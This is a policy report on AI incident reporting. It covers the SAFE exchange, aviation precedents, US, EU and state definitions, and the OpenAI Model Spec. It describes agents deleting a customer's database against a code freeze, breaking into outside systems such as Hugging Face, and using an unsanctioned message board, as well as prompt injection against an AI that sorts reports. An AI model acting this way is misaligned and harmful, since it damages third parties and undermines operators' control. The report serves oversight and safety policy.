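Weatherford said that hundreds of companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them. More members would mean more reports, especially from companies that deploy agents. But these members would be a poor substitute for the developers of the most widely used models, which can see failures across many customers. OpenAI said in October that it supported common rules for reporting incidents, through legislation or regulation, but it did not commit to a deadline of its own.

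SAFE was still a proposal in early September, when the alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed it as the current request for comments. The Linux Foundation took over stewardship of the alliance that month. The alliance's partners then worked with Nvidia and Microsoft on a separate set of tools for assessing models, which Nvidia released on 1 December (Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026)). The alliance does not appear to have announced adopting SAFE or receiving any reports through it.

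### How aviation protects people who report

The Linux Foundation cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as a model. Pilots and others use it to report their own mistakes and close calls, and TinyFish describes how it protects them:

1. The reporter sends the report to NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rules and can penalise pilots, does not receive it.
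2. NASA removes identifying information before anyone else sees the report.
3. NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter and keeps no copy. The reporter can use it as proof of filing.
4. If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, it waives the fine, provided that the violation was inadvertent and the reporter disclosed it within ten days.

The waiver does not cover criminal offences, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders. TinyFish says people have filed more than a million reports over several decades and no reporter's identity has ever been compromised. It credits these protections for the volume of reports, which is plausible, since a pilot who fears a penalty has a clear reason to file.

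SAFE would differ from ASRS in what it collects. ASRS works from what people choose to write. Boitano told Axios that investigators under the NASA system can use data from flight recorders, but it is normally accident investigators who depend on recorders. A break-in at another company resembles an accident more than a close call, so SAFE would combine voluntary reporting with accident investigation, which aviation keeps separate. Pilots also get no waiver for accidents.

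SAFE also differs from ASRS in who receives the reports. TinyFish objects that they would go to the alliance itself rather than to an independent third party. The Linux Foundation proposes independent governance, so the final design could meet this objection, but the alliance would have to decide who can read a report before the identifying details are removed. If the government observers came from an agency that can fine members, and saw reports that still identified the company, SAFE would lose the separation from the regulator that ASRS gets by having NASA receive its reports.

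A duty to report can coexist with protection for the people involved, as it does in European aviation law. Pustozerova and colleagues point to EU Regulation 376/2014, which has both mandatory and voluntary reporting. It requires the removal of identities and follows the principle of "just culture", under which people are not punished for honest mistakes but remain answerable for serious misconduct. The researchers suggest a similar approach for the reports that AI companies will have to submit to governments.

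SAFE has a weaker duty to report incidents and little protection for companies that do. Members would agree to report, but a company that finds the duty inconvenient can choose not to join. TinyFish says that removing identities is so far only a design principle.

### Safe harbour and the alliance's reply

The most important feature missing from SAFE is a legal safe harbour, a rule that shields people from penalties or liability if they meet certain conditions. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". The article argues that if a company is sued, the opposing lawyer can demand the logs it preserved for SAFE, and that companies will act with that risk in mind.

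This argument is weaker for serious incidents than for near misses. A US company that expects a lawsuit over a break-in generally has to preserve the relevant evidence anyway, so SAFE would add little to what a court could see. A near miss causes no loss and is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, but a SAFE report would create a dated record that the company knew about a weakness. If the same agent later caused a loss, a customer's lawyer could use that record to argue that the company had been negligent.

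*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists estimating risks for insurance policies among the uses of incident information. That would help insurers set fair prices, but a company might also reasonably fear that an honest report would raise its premium.

Copying the ASRS waiver would solve only part of this. The waiver concerns the FAA's penalties, and a pilot's main fear is often the regulator. A software company may worry more about customers, investors and the courts, and the alliance can't grant immunity from any of them. Its members could promise by contract not to use one another's reports in lawsuits, but the promise would not bind a patient, a regulator or a company outside the alliance, so a full safe harbour would need legislation.

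The alliance replies that security companies already share information about threats readily. Julien Soriano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. Companies do benefit from warnings about attackers they have in common, but those warnings describe somebody else's wrongdoing, whereas a SAFE report would often describe the reporter's own agent breaking into a stranger's computers. Soriano was also speaking in the first days of the proposal, before anyone had needed to file an embarrassing report.

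Weatherford was more cautious in October. He acknowledged that commercial pressures would always lead some companies to ask whether sharing was in their interest, and said that the alliance's success depended on its participants. Concern about trade secrets is one reason companies hesitate to share. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention, where worries about exposing intellectual property contributed to under-reporting.

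### The Frontier Model Forum's narrower exchange

The developers missing from SAFE already share some information elsewhere. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and one of its purposes is to provide secure channels for this. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, lists three kinds of information that the forum shares:

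- vulnerabilities and weaknesses in advanced models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks.

The forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. The Replit deletion would fit none of its three headings, because the agent deleted a database without an attacker or a dangerous capability. The forum's channels would not necessarily reach a hospital that had rented a member's model, either. SAFE would cover more kinds of organisation and more of the system around the model, but the forum includes developers that SAFE lacks. Microsoft belongs to both, but confidentiality would presumably prevent it from passing reports between them.

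The slides distinguish information sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions, from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to an authority after an event. SAFE would mix the two, since it has the deadlines of a reporting scheme but sends the reports to other companies. The slides warn against designing an information-sharing scheme that accidentally triggers a legal duty to report. For example, if a company filed a SAFE report on Thursday stating that customer records had leaked, the report would be good evidence that the company knew by then, and a legal deadline might run from that day.

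The forum is also trying to give its members a common measure of severity. In November 2026 it published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes. The draft gives a score from 0 to 3 for each of four things:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
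- how easy it is to use;
- how easy it is to discover.

The first score limits the rest, so a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new can't rate highly however easy it is to use. As freely available tools improve, the same jailbreak will get a lower score. This makes sense for deciding what to fix today, but anyone comparing a record from 2026 with one from 2028 would need to know what attackers could do in each year. The forum is collecting comments on the draft until 21 December and advises against relying on it in the meantime.

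### How much detail identifies a company

An exchange that removes names may still reveal who filed a report. Suppose SAFE publishes the model, the kind of tool and the sector for each incident, with 10 models, 8 kinds of tool and 12 sectors. There are

10 × 8 × 12 = 960

possible categories. If SAFE received 59 reports, the number of incidents in Manifold's ledger, the average category would contain 0.06 reports. If the reports fell at random and evenly across *C* categories, the chance that a given one of *n* reports would be alone in its category is

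(1 − 1/*C*)ⁿ⁻¹.

With 960 categories and 59 reports, this is about 94%.

| Details published | Categories | Average reports per category | Reports alone in their category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, tool and sector | 960 | 0.06 | About 56 of 59 |
| Tool and sector | 96 | 0.6 | About 32 of 59 |
| Three broad kinds of tool and four broad sectors | 12 | 4.9 | Fewer than 1 |

Real reports would be spread unevenly across categories. Coding agents at software companies might fill one category, while a hospital's scheduling agent might be the only one in another, so unusual reporters would have the least protection.

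Whether the only report in a category identifies its source depends on how many organisations could have filed it. Readers can't tell which hospital filed a report if 500 use the same model for scheduling, but if only two do, the one that didn't file it will know that the other did. The exchange therefore needs to know how many organisations could have filed a report as well as how many did, and companies may not want to supply that information either. Some incidents would be recognisable under any scheme. For example, removing OpenAI's name from an account of 700 agents attacking a host of AI models would do little to conceal the company's identity.

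Coarser categories protect reporters but make reports less informative. With the 12 broad categories, the hospital might learn that agents in public services had misused communication tools, but not whether its own model had been involved.

Pustozerova and colleagues mention differential privacy as another protection. The exchange would add random noise to each published count so that including or omitting any one report would hardly change what readers see. Laplace noise with a privacy parameter of 1, a common setting, has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Nearly everything published would be noise with 960 categories averaging 0.06 reports each, but with 12 categories averaging 4.9, readers could still see roughly where the reports were concentrated.

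A better approach is to give different readers different amounts of detail. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that a report's contents should depend on whether it is for the public, for reproducing the incident or for a court. SAFE's reviewers could read the full trajectory and publish only a test based on it. The hospital could then check whether its own model fails the test, without learning whose model failed first. This avoids much of the loss of detail caused by coarse categories, but it would not work for every incident, because a test for a very unusual tool might itself identify the company.

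### Attacks on the exchange

A system that collects reports of companies' failures would attract people who want to misuse it. Pustozerova and colleagues discuss several ways to do so, most of which are easier if the exchange can't tell who is sending the reports.

False reports can waste reviewers' time and help a company identify which of its rivals have reported incidents. Suppose the exchange publishes a category only when it contains at least five reports. A company could file four invented ones and wait. If the category appeared, the company would learn that someone else had filed a real report, and in a small category it might guess who. Invented reports could also lead SAFE to recommend an unnecessary control, or a detection rule that blocks a competitor's legitimate agent.

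An attacker might also cause an incident so that the victim has to disclose sensitive information. If the rules required a company to submit its agent's prompts and tool descriptions after a breach, even a small breach could put those secrets in the exchange, where they might be leaked or carelessly published. The company should therefore keep more records than it submits. Credentials need particular care, because SAFE's reviewers need to know which account an agent used but don't need a working password.

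Altered logs are harder to deal with because a compromised agent may have changed the record, or the company may have left out an embarrassing part, before the report reached SAFE. Reviewers could compare the company's log with one kept by the affected organisation, if SAFE has a way to ask for it. There may be no second log for a near miss, so near-miss reports, which the exchange needs most, are among the hardest to check.

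If reviewers use an AI agent to sort the reports, the reports can expose it to prompt injection. An incident report on prompt injection will often contain the text that misled the first agent, and that text might also mislead the sorting agent. An attacker could also write a report to make the sorting agent disclose other companies' submissions. Reviewers would be wise to give the sorting agent one report at a time and no means of sending anything out.

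Vetting members would keep out many false reports, and the Linux Foundation already vets applicants to the alliance. But the exchange would then have to know who its reporters are, at least for a time. NASA can return the identifying part of a form and keep no copy, whereas SAFE expects the same company to provide an update after 90 days. As a compromise, a separate custodian could check each member's identity and issue a case number for the member to use in every later message. The reviewers could then ask questions without learning the company's name, although the logs might still reveal it.

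## Incidents as governments define them

Joining SAFE is voluntary, but by the end of 2026 the EU and California legally required some AI developers to report incidents to a public authority. New York was about to do the same, and three US federal agencies had published voluntary advice on the subject. An authority that receives reports from many companies could look for failures the companies have in common, and authorities could pool their reports. But their definitions of an incident differ, so a deleted database or a leaked email counts under only some of them.

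### The US practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. "Super intelligence" here means AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, President Trump signed an order on 29 September directing federal agencies to use the new term in official communications, and the term covers the same technologies that federal law calls AI.

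The document introduces the term "control incident". According to the National Law Review, this is an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set, either to define the task or to ensure human oversight. The limits can be implicit, so an operator need not have forbidden the exact action. Examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movement of physical machinery. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

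An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. The retailer's agent emptied the orders table because a stranger told it to in a bug report, so the deletion was instructed and would not be a control incident. It could have been one if the agent had emptied the table because it misjudged what the developer wanted.

The agencies contrast control incidents with cybersecurity incidents, a term defined in federal law. In a cybersecurity incident, somebody targets a system or its information, while in a control incident the AI system itself causes the problem. One event can be both. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face.

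The "operator" is harder to identify once an agent is on sale. In its own tests, a laboratory both runs the agent and sets its limits. Replit ran its agent and allowed it to write to live data, but the customer, Lemkin, imposed the code freeze. If only Replit's limits count, the agent may not have breached any.

This matters less for the agencies' intended readers. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying the guidance is for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones "with reduced safeguards". Companies that deploy such agents may also apply it.

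The last three of the ten practices concern reporting. Operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including organisations it used only to reach another target, and give them timelines and transcripts. They should meet any legal duty to report, for example to CISA. After that, they should voluntarily share control incidents and near misses with NIST's AI centre and its counterpart at the NSA, focusing on what the agent did without permission and why. They should also publish details where appropriate, as early as they can.

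To help investigators, the practices recommend keeping the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its reasoning and even the tool calls that a control rejected. They also recommend that people verify the key facts and that operators cross-check them using models from a different family than the model under investigation.

### Reporting duties in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop an AI system and put it on the market, to report incidents. The European Commission's *Article 73*, the official text of this rule, covers only "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement, critical infrastructure and products such as medical devices. A general coding agent or a hospital agent that only books routine appointments would not normally be in this category.

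Providers must report a "serious incident". Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces the definition from Article 3(49), under which an incident or malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
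- serious harm to property or the environment.

*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) notes that any one of the four is enough, and that the approach broadly agrees with the OECD's. But the EU's threshold is higher for some kinds of harm. A modest financial loss can count as an incident under the OECD's definition, while the EU's requires serious harm to property.

The provider's 15-day reporting period can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, even if the provider doesn't know yet. If a hospital discovers a serious incident on the first of the month and tells the provider on the tenth, the provider may already have used most of that time. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The provider must also inform the authority before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. This could apply when an engineer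 changes an agent's harness to see whether the failure disappears.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* dates the start of the reporting duty to 2 August 2026. But under the amendments, the main requirements for high-risk systems, including the logging rules, apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A provider may therefore have to report an incident before the law requires it to keep the logs needed to explain it.

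Reports under Article 73 will also omit some incidents that other laws already cover. Providers have to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73 when their high-risk system is a medical device or a safety component of one, or when they have equivalent reporting duties under another EU law. If an AI-controlled medical device killed a patient, the provider would report the death through the system for medical devices. Anyone compiling a complete list of AI incidents would have to search both sets of reports.

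Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives these developers a voluntary way to show that they comply, and its Commitment 9 sets out how to report serious incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues call it the EU's most operationally detailed instrument on incident reporting.

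Under Commitment 9, developers should report the chain of events, the harm, the model involved and an analysis of the root cause. They should also report related patterns they have noticed, which can include near misses. After the first report, they send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Like SAFE's schedule, this one puts early notice before full analysis.

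The duty falls on the model's developer, who may know little about what happened. If the incident involving Replit's customer Lemkin had counted as serious under this rule, Anthropic would have had to report it, because Replit's agent ran on Anthropic's models. The deadline runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved, and in a case like Lemkin's it might learn that from a news article.

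### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", who have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
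- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of a few listed dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

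The fourth kind of incident, deception by a model, is the only one that doesn't require injury or other harm. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count, but a developer that discovers the same behaviour during ordinary coding work may have to report it. This exception protects developers who test thoroughly, although it depends on what they say a test was for.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to the later federal idea of a control incident. It covered a model acting on its own in ways its user had not requested, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. Amendments then largely replaced the bill's terms with California's, so the two states will receive similar reports on different deadlines.

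| Rule | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US practices (voluntary) | None of their own | Affected organisations, then NIST and the NSA | Whatever the operator thinks appropriate |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The national authority, or the EU's AI Office if the provider built the system on its own general-purpose model | Nothing automatically |
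| EU Code, Commitment 9 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | The AI Office | Nothing automatically |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police in an emergency | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | An annual report by that office |

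A hospital trying to learn from another company's failure would get very little from any of these reporting rules. National authorities in the EU must immediately notify the European Commission of every serious incident, but nobody has to tell other deployers. California's summary will combine incidents from a small number of developers, so the state may have to leave out most of the useful detail to keep the developers anonymous.

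### Four events under six definitions

Take four events, each close to a case that has already come up:

- **Deletion.** A coding agent deletes a customer's data against instructions. Nobody has attacked it.
- **Leak.** An email assistant sends private messages to a stranger because of a prompt injection.
- **Break-in.** An unreleased agent, during a test, enters an outside company's systems.
- **Blocked attempt.** An agent that nobody has attacked tries to delete live data, and a monitor stops it.

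The answers in the table are interpretations of the definitions, since no authority has ruled on these events. The row for NIST's drafts uses the working definitions that Raunak and Cihon presented in May.

| Definition | Deletion | Leak | Break-in | Blocked attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Yes | Yes | If harm resulted; otherwise a hazard | No, a hazard |
| US control incident | Yes, if the instructions count as the operator's limits | No | Yes | Near miss |
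| NIST's drafts of May 2026 | AI-induced incident | AI cybersecurity incident | AI-induced incident, if harm resulted | No |
| EU, Article 73 | Only if the system is high-risk and the loss serious | Only if the system is high-risk | Probably not, as the agent is not on the market | No |
| EU Code, Commitment 9 | Only if the loss was serious | If the breach was serious | Probably, as a cyberattack | No |
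| California and New York | No | No | Rarely | Rarely |

The OECD counts the leak as an incident because private messages reached a stranger, regardless of who was to blame. The US practices exclude it because an adversary gave the instruction. Applying the US definition therefore requires knowing why the agent acted, which can be hard to establish, as the Replit case shows. If an email assistant forwarded a payroll file and the company's logs didn't show whether it had read a planted message, the OECD could count the event immediately, but nobody could say whether it was a control incident under the US definition.

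Some events also have two causes. A planted message might tell an agent to open a website, where the agent finds a password and uses it, arguably without being instructed to. The National Law Review describes prompt injection as "not the primary cause of a control incident". Under that wording, such an event could count as a control incident, but it's unclear whether it does.

The definitions classify the blocked attempt differently because only some of them require harm. The US practices treat a breach of the operator's limits as serious even if it causes no harm. If the agent had got past one control before the monitor stopped it, the event might even be a full control incident. In AISI's July tests, investigators found unauthorised activity in 10 runs and no resulting harm. All 10 could be control incidents under the US definition, while the OECD would probably class them as hazards.

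NIST's drafts treat near misses inconsistently. The definition for attacks, taken from a federal playbook, includes any event that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition for malfunctions requires that the AI caused harm. NIST's draft would therefore include a case where an attacker's planted message nearly made an agent delete a database, but not one where the agent nearly did so unprompted. The October practices cover unprompted near misses by agents in training and testing.

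The amount of harm matters most in California and New York. Losing 1,206 contact records hurts one business, but the damage is far below $1 billion. Even the Hugging Face intrusion might not have been reportable under SB 53, because nobody appears to have been hurt. That would depend on whether the agents' use of an unsanctioned message board amounted to deceiving OpenAI, and whether it showed a greater catastrophic risk. These thresholds make sense for a state office tracking disasters and their early signs, but they would be a poor way to collect the ordinary failures from which most companies could learn.

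Whether Article 73 or the US practices apply to the break-in may depend on the agent's stage of development. Article 73 covers systems on the EU market, so it excludes an agent that exists only in a laboratory. The US practices are mainly for such agents. The same kind of event could therefore be relevant only to the US practices before an agent's release and only to Article 73 afterwards, even if the agent had not changed.

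Anthropic's summer break-ins are the same kind of event but harder to classify, because its models had been told they were in an offline simulation. A model that is asked to attack a simulated company, and reaches a real one because someone misconfigured the network, has arguably followed its instructions. The US practices list exploiting a weakness introduced by human error as an example of a control incident, which suggests these cases would count. The question does not arise under SAFE's draft, where intent is irrelevant.

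Other laws spread incident records across more authorities. The leaked email might not be a serious incident under Article 73, but EU data protection law would usually require the company to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours. That authority's form covers the personal data involved and the people affected, but may not cover the model, the harness or the planted text. Pustozerova and colleagues also point out that the duty in Article 73 depends on harm, not compromise, so it does not cover weaknesses such as EchoLeak unless they cause one of the listed outcomes.

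### Why counts from different authorities can't be added

A group of companies might have 100 events in a year: 40 deletions, 30 leaks, 10 break-ins that did no harm and 20 blocked attempts. A body using the OECD's definition would record 70 incidents (the deletions and leaks). A body using the US definition would record 50 control incidents (the deletions and break-ins) and 20 near misses.

Adding the two totals gives 120 incidents, more than the number of events, because both totals include the 40 deletions. If the companies then prevented every leak, the OECD count would fall from 70 to 40, while the US count would stay at 50. Officials could accurately report either great progress or none, depending on which count they used.

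Removing duplicates would help with the total but not with the trend. It would also be difficult, because the two bodies may receive reports of the same event from different companies. For example, OpenAI might report a break-in by its agents as a control incident, while Hugging Face might report an intruder on its servers. Unless the reports share an identifier, or at least give the time and the system involved, an analyst could easily count them as two events.

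Records can still be pooled if they state the facts on which the definitions depend. For each event, a database could have separate entries for:

1. whether anyone attacked or deliberately misdirected the agent, with "unknown" as a possible answer;
2. which limit the agent breached or nearly breached, and who had set it;
3. what harm resulted, to whom, and how much;
4. whether the system was in training, in testing or on the market, and what it was for;
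5. which model was involved and who ran it.

A control incident would then be any record in which no attacker was involved and the agent significantly breached an operator's limit. An Article 73 case would be any record with a listed harm and a high-risk system on the market. Each authority could keep its own definition and count its cases from the same records. Somebody would still have to judge what is "significant" or "serious", but others could see that judgement and apply a different threshold.

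### Attempts at a common format

The OECD has the most developed common format. Its *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) started with 88 possible criteria, from sources including the OECD's own monitor and the AI Incident Database, and reduced them to 29. Seven are compulsory, and the other 22 cover details such as the type and severity of harm, the people affected, the industry, the data and the model. Because so few are compulsory, journalists, members of the public and developers can all complete a report.

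The framework covers all kinds of AI, which limits its use for agents. A reporter can record the harm and how autonomous the system was, but would have to describe the tool calls and the source of the instructions in free text. Researchers could use these reports to answer the third question in the list above well, but the first two less reliably. Adding a short supplement for agents would be easier than persuading governments to adopt a new format.

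The EU has moved some way towards the OECD's approach. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) reports that the European Commission published a draft reporting template with its draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, and Taylor Wessing (2025) adds that the guidance is meant to align with the OECD's monitor. The European Commission (2025) states in the draft that the guidance does not cover the separate duty for general-purpose models. A company that sells both a model and a high-risk product built on it may therefore have to report similar facts in two formats.

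In the United States, NIST published the findings of its May workshop as Internal Report 8621. Participants asked for common formats for documenting and reporting incidents and for consistent terms to classify them, according to ExecutiveGov. They also warned that model developers, cloud companies and resellers may hold the records an investigator needs. They proposed contracts that give customers audit rights, notice of incidents and a commitment to preserve evidence. A hospital that rents a model could ask for such terms without waiting for a new law, although a small hospital may have little power to insist on them.

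NIST also plans to revise Special Publication 800-61, its main guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended harm. NIST may also change its guides to log management and to sharing information about threats, but none of this work has a deadline.

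Two parts would suit the specialists who handle each kind of incident, but responders may not know at first which part they need, as with separate forms for security and safety. In another set of slides from the workshop, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) makes the related point that AI can have different roles in different events, such as the target of an attack or a tool for deceiving people.

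A Eurasia Review columnist proposes a short international record for cases where an agent breaches or nearly breaches its limits. It would state the agent's original assignment and tools, what the agent did beyond the assignment, how people detected and stopped it, the effects on outsiders, and the conditions under which work resumed. It would also separate observed behaviour from guesses about the agent's intentions, which is a good rule for any format and would have helped in the Replit case.

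Congress has considered more formal arrangements. A Senate bill would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA. Senator Edward Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, introduced in September, would create a five-member body to investigate major incidents, with no regulatory role. Such a board could establish causes that can't be determined from a reporting form, though only for a few cases a year.

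### Victims and deployed agents

The columnist in TechRadar objects that the October practices are written for the laboratories and neglect everyone else. By his account, about half of the unauthorised actions that four laboratories disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. The victims included a security company, an Australian government health portal and Hugging Face, and none of them was training or testing an agent at the time.

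He also finds that the practices' advice on monitoring covers the model, the harness, the host computer and the network, but omits the accounts, access tokens and permissions through which a deployed agent acts on other systems. A company whose software an outside agent has entered usually can't see that agent's reasoning or harness, but it can see which account logged in and what the account did, from logs the agent doesn't write. Similarly, the practices advise a laboratory to revoke credentials under its own control, which leaves the victim to find and cancel any access the agent obtained on the victim's side.

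Mitiga, the columnist's company, sells security services to businesses like these, so it benefits if they feel neglected. His point about access logs is still right, and is consistent with what the Replit case showed about independent evidence. His complaint that the practices overlook victims is only partly fair, since one of the ten covers notifying victims and giving them timelines and transcripts. However, the practices offer victims little help in investigating for themselves.

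The scope is narrow for good reasons. Laboratories run their most capable agents before release, sometimes with safeguards switched off, and all the best-known break-ins of the summer came from that setting. Only a few organisations do this work, so the agencies could consult many of them and expect them to read a detailed document. *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, notes that the practices collect existing methods in a single checklist and contain no fundamentally new ones. Organisations could therefore start using them quickly.

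Excluding prompt injection is also defensible. Security teams already have procedures for attacks, and an attack needs a different remedy from an agent that exceeds its task on its own. A laboratory that counted the two together could not tell whether a fall in incidents meant that its agents were becoming more obedient or that its attackers were less active. NIST has said that later phases may address agentic AI more widely, according to ExecutiveGov.

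The definition may be adopted more widely than the advice that accompanies it. The National Law Review expects the government's terms to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits, even though the practices are voluntary. For example, an insurer might ask a retailer how many control incidents its agents had last year. If strangers had tricked the agents into leaking customer data ten times, the retailer could truthfully answer "none". To learn how risky the agents were, the insurer would also have to ask about attacks and about the attempts that a monitor stopped.

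## Common rules of behaviour: the OpenAI Model Spec and the AIUC-1 standard

A record of one company's failure protects another company's agent only if someone turns it into a rule that agent follows. Large developers write such rules for their own models, and the rules also apply, to some degree, to products built on those models. Other organisations have begun to write rules for agents from any vendor.

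One request is enough to compare these rules. An employee of the retailer asks an agent with access to the company's files to "clean up old files on the shared drive". The drive holds duplicate exports, invoices the company must keep for the tax authorities, and the folder of a designer who is on leave. The employee hasn't said what counts as old or whether cleaning up includes deleting.

### Whose instructions prevail under the Model Spec

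The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values that now organise it: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

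When instructions conflict, a "chain of command" determines which one applies. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give its five levels of authority, from highest to lowest:

1. Root: rules in the Spec that nobody can override in a conversation.
2. System: instructions that OpenAI sets for a particular product.
3. Developer: instructions from whoever builds an application on the model.
4. User: instructions from the person using the application.
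5. Guideline: defaults that the context can displace without anyone mentioning them.

OpenAI also assigns each of its own rules to one of these levels. A user-level rule applies until the user, or someone with more authority, explicitly overrides it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the October version with the previous one and found the hierarchy essentially unchanged.

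The retailer's IT department set up the agent, so the department has the developer's authority. If it has told the agent never to delete anything in the finance folder, the agent keeps the invoices even if the employee asks it to delete them. If the department has said nothing about the folder, the agent has to work out what the employee wants.

Text inside the files normally has no authority, so the agent should treat an instruction in a document telling AI tools to delete a folder as information only. But in October 2025 OpenAI clarified that a model may sometimes treat a tool's output as having implicit authority, if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. For example, the agent could sensibly follow a note at the top of the drive permitting staff to delete anything in "temp" after 90 days. But an attacker could plant a very similar note, and the agent would have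 to tell the two apart.

A later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same person, but only if the person clearly means it to. In an example that thezvi describes, a user asks the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and later orders a cake. The model should check first, unless the user acknowledges the earlier instruction. Similarly, if the employee said last month that nobody should touch the design folder, a general request to clean up doesn't cancel that. Under this rule, an agent that still had Lemkin's code freeze instruction in its input would have had to ask him before changing the database.

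### How far the agent may go

In September 2025 OpenAI added two principles to the Model Spec for agents that act in the world. The first limits an agent to an agreed scope of autonomy, like a consultant's contract. The user must agree, explicitly or implicitly, to the actions, intermediate goals and costs. The second covers side effects. The agent should prefer reversible methods, minimise irreversible actions, disclose any it takes, and cause as little disruption as it can.

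On the shared drive, the employee has implicitly agreed to let the agent read file dates and look for duplicates. The agent could reasonably move the duplicates to an archive folder and report what it moved. It should ask before permanently deleting files, because the employee may not have agreed to that. Buying more storage or changing other people's access rights would be outside the scope, even if it made the drive tidier.

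OpenAI doesn't want literal obedience either. In an example from Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes those assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. The cleaning agent should therefore state that it treated files unopened for two years as old. It can also warn the employee that they may regret a choice, but it should not treat that prediction as the employee's decision.

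The October revision also added a rule that GPT, as the Spec now calls the model, should not get round a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly. If the agent is blocked from deleting a file on the drive, it may not overwrite the file with a blank one or ask another agent with wider permissions to delete it. A new section requires the model to support human oversight and correction, including attempts to shut it down, and to make its actions easy to follow.

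### What the agent owes third parties

The designer on leave never spoke to the agent but could lose months of work. Under the Spec, minimising harm includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences, and care includes considering the circumstances of the people it affects. An agent that knows about the leave should realise that the designer's files look old only because the designer has been away.

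The agent should also be careful about sharing what it learns. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model knows about a user's peanut allergy only from an old restaurant order. Before ordering pad thai from a new restaurant, it should mention the allergy to the user and offer to add a note, rather than tell the restaurant without asking. If the cleaning agent learned from an email that the designer was ill, it could leave the folder alone without mentioning the illness in a report to the whole team.

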